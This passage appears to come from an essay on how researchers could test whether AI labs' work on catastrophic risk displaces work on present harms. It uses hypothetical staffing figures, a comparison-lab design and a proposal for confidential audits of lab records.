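None of these surveys asked lab managers to divide a fixed budget, though that experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign each manager to read either a memo on catastrophic risk or a neutral one, then ask them to divide 100 months of staff time among proposals on future risks, present harms and products. The distraction argument would gain support if the catastrophic risk memo led managers to take time from present harms, but not if they took it from products instead. However, managers may choose differently when real colleagues and deadlines are involved.

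A study of real decisions would need a change that made future risks more urgent without directly affecting work on present harms, such as a new capability threshold for cyberattacks. It would also need a similar lab that had not made the change. The figures below are hypothetical months of staff time per quarter.

| Research | Lab with new threshold, before | After | Comparison lab, before | After |
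|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future risks | 100 | 140 | 80 | 80 |
| Present harms | 50 | 45 | 40 | 44 |

Work on present harms fell from 50 months to 45 at the lab with the new threshold, but grew by 10% at the comparison lab. With the same growth, the first lab would have reached 55 months, ten more than it did. Its future-risk research grew by 40 months, so a quarter of that growth came at the expense of work on present harms. If work on present harms at the comparison lab had instead fallen from 40 months to 36, the first lab's 10% decline would match the general trend, and there would be no sign of displacement.

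To do this properly, researchers would need several years of records from before and after the change:

- staff time on each project, including tests before release
- computing power that each team requested and received
- transfers, with each person's old and new project
- vacancies that managers opened, filled or cancelled
- proposals that managers rejected

Two people would classify the projects independently without knowing their dates, with an extra category for work that addresses both present harms and future risks, such as research on sycophancy. Otherwise a lab could seem to have stopped studying present harms just by renaming a project.

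The timing of the change could also mislead researchers. A lab might adopt a threshold because it had already decided to move staff, so researchers should check whether the two labs were following similar trends before the change. The Hugging Face attack would be a poor event to study because OpenAI paused training and reassigned people for several reasons at once.

Competitors could learn from these records what a company is building, so an outside auditor could examine them in confidence and publish only percentages. There are so few leading labs that one unusual company could still skew the average, so the records of staff transfers might be the most useful part. If several people left a project on emotional dependence to test for cyberattacks, and nobody replaced them, the auditor could ask their managers why.
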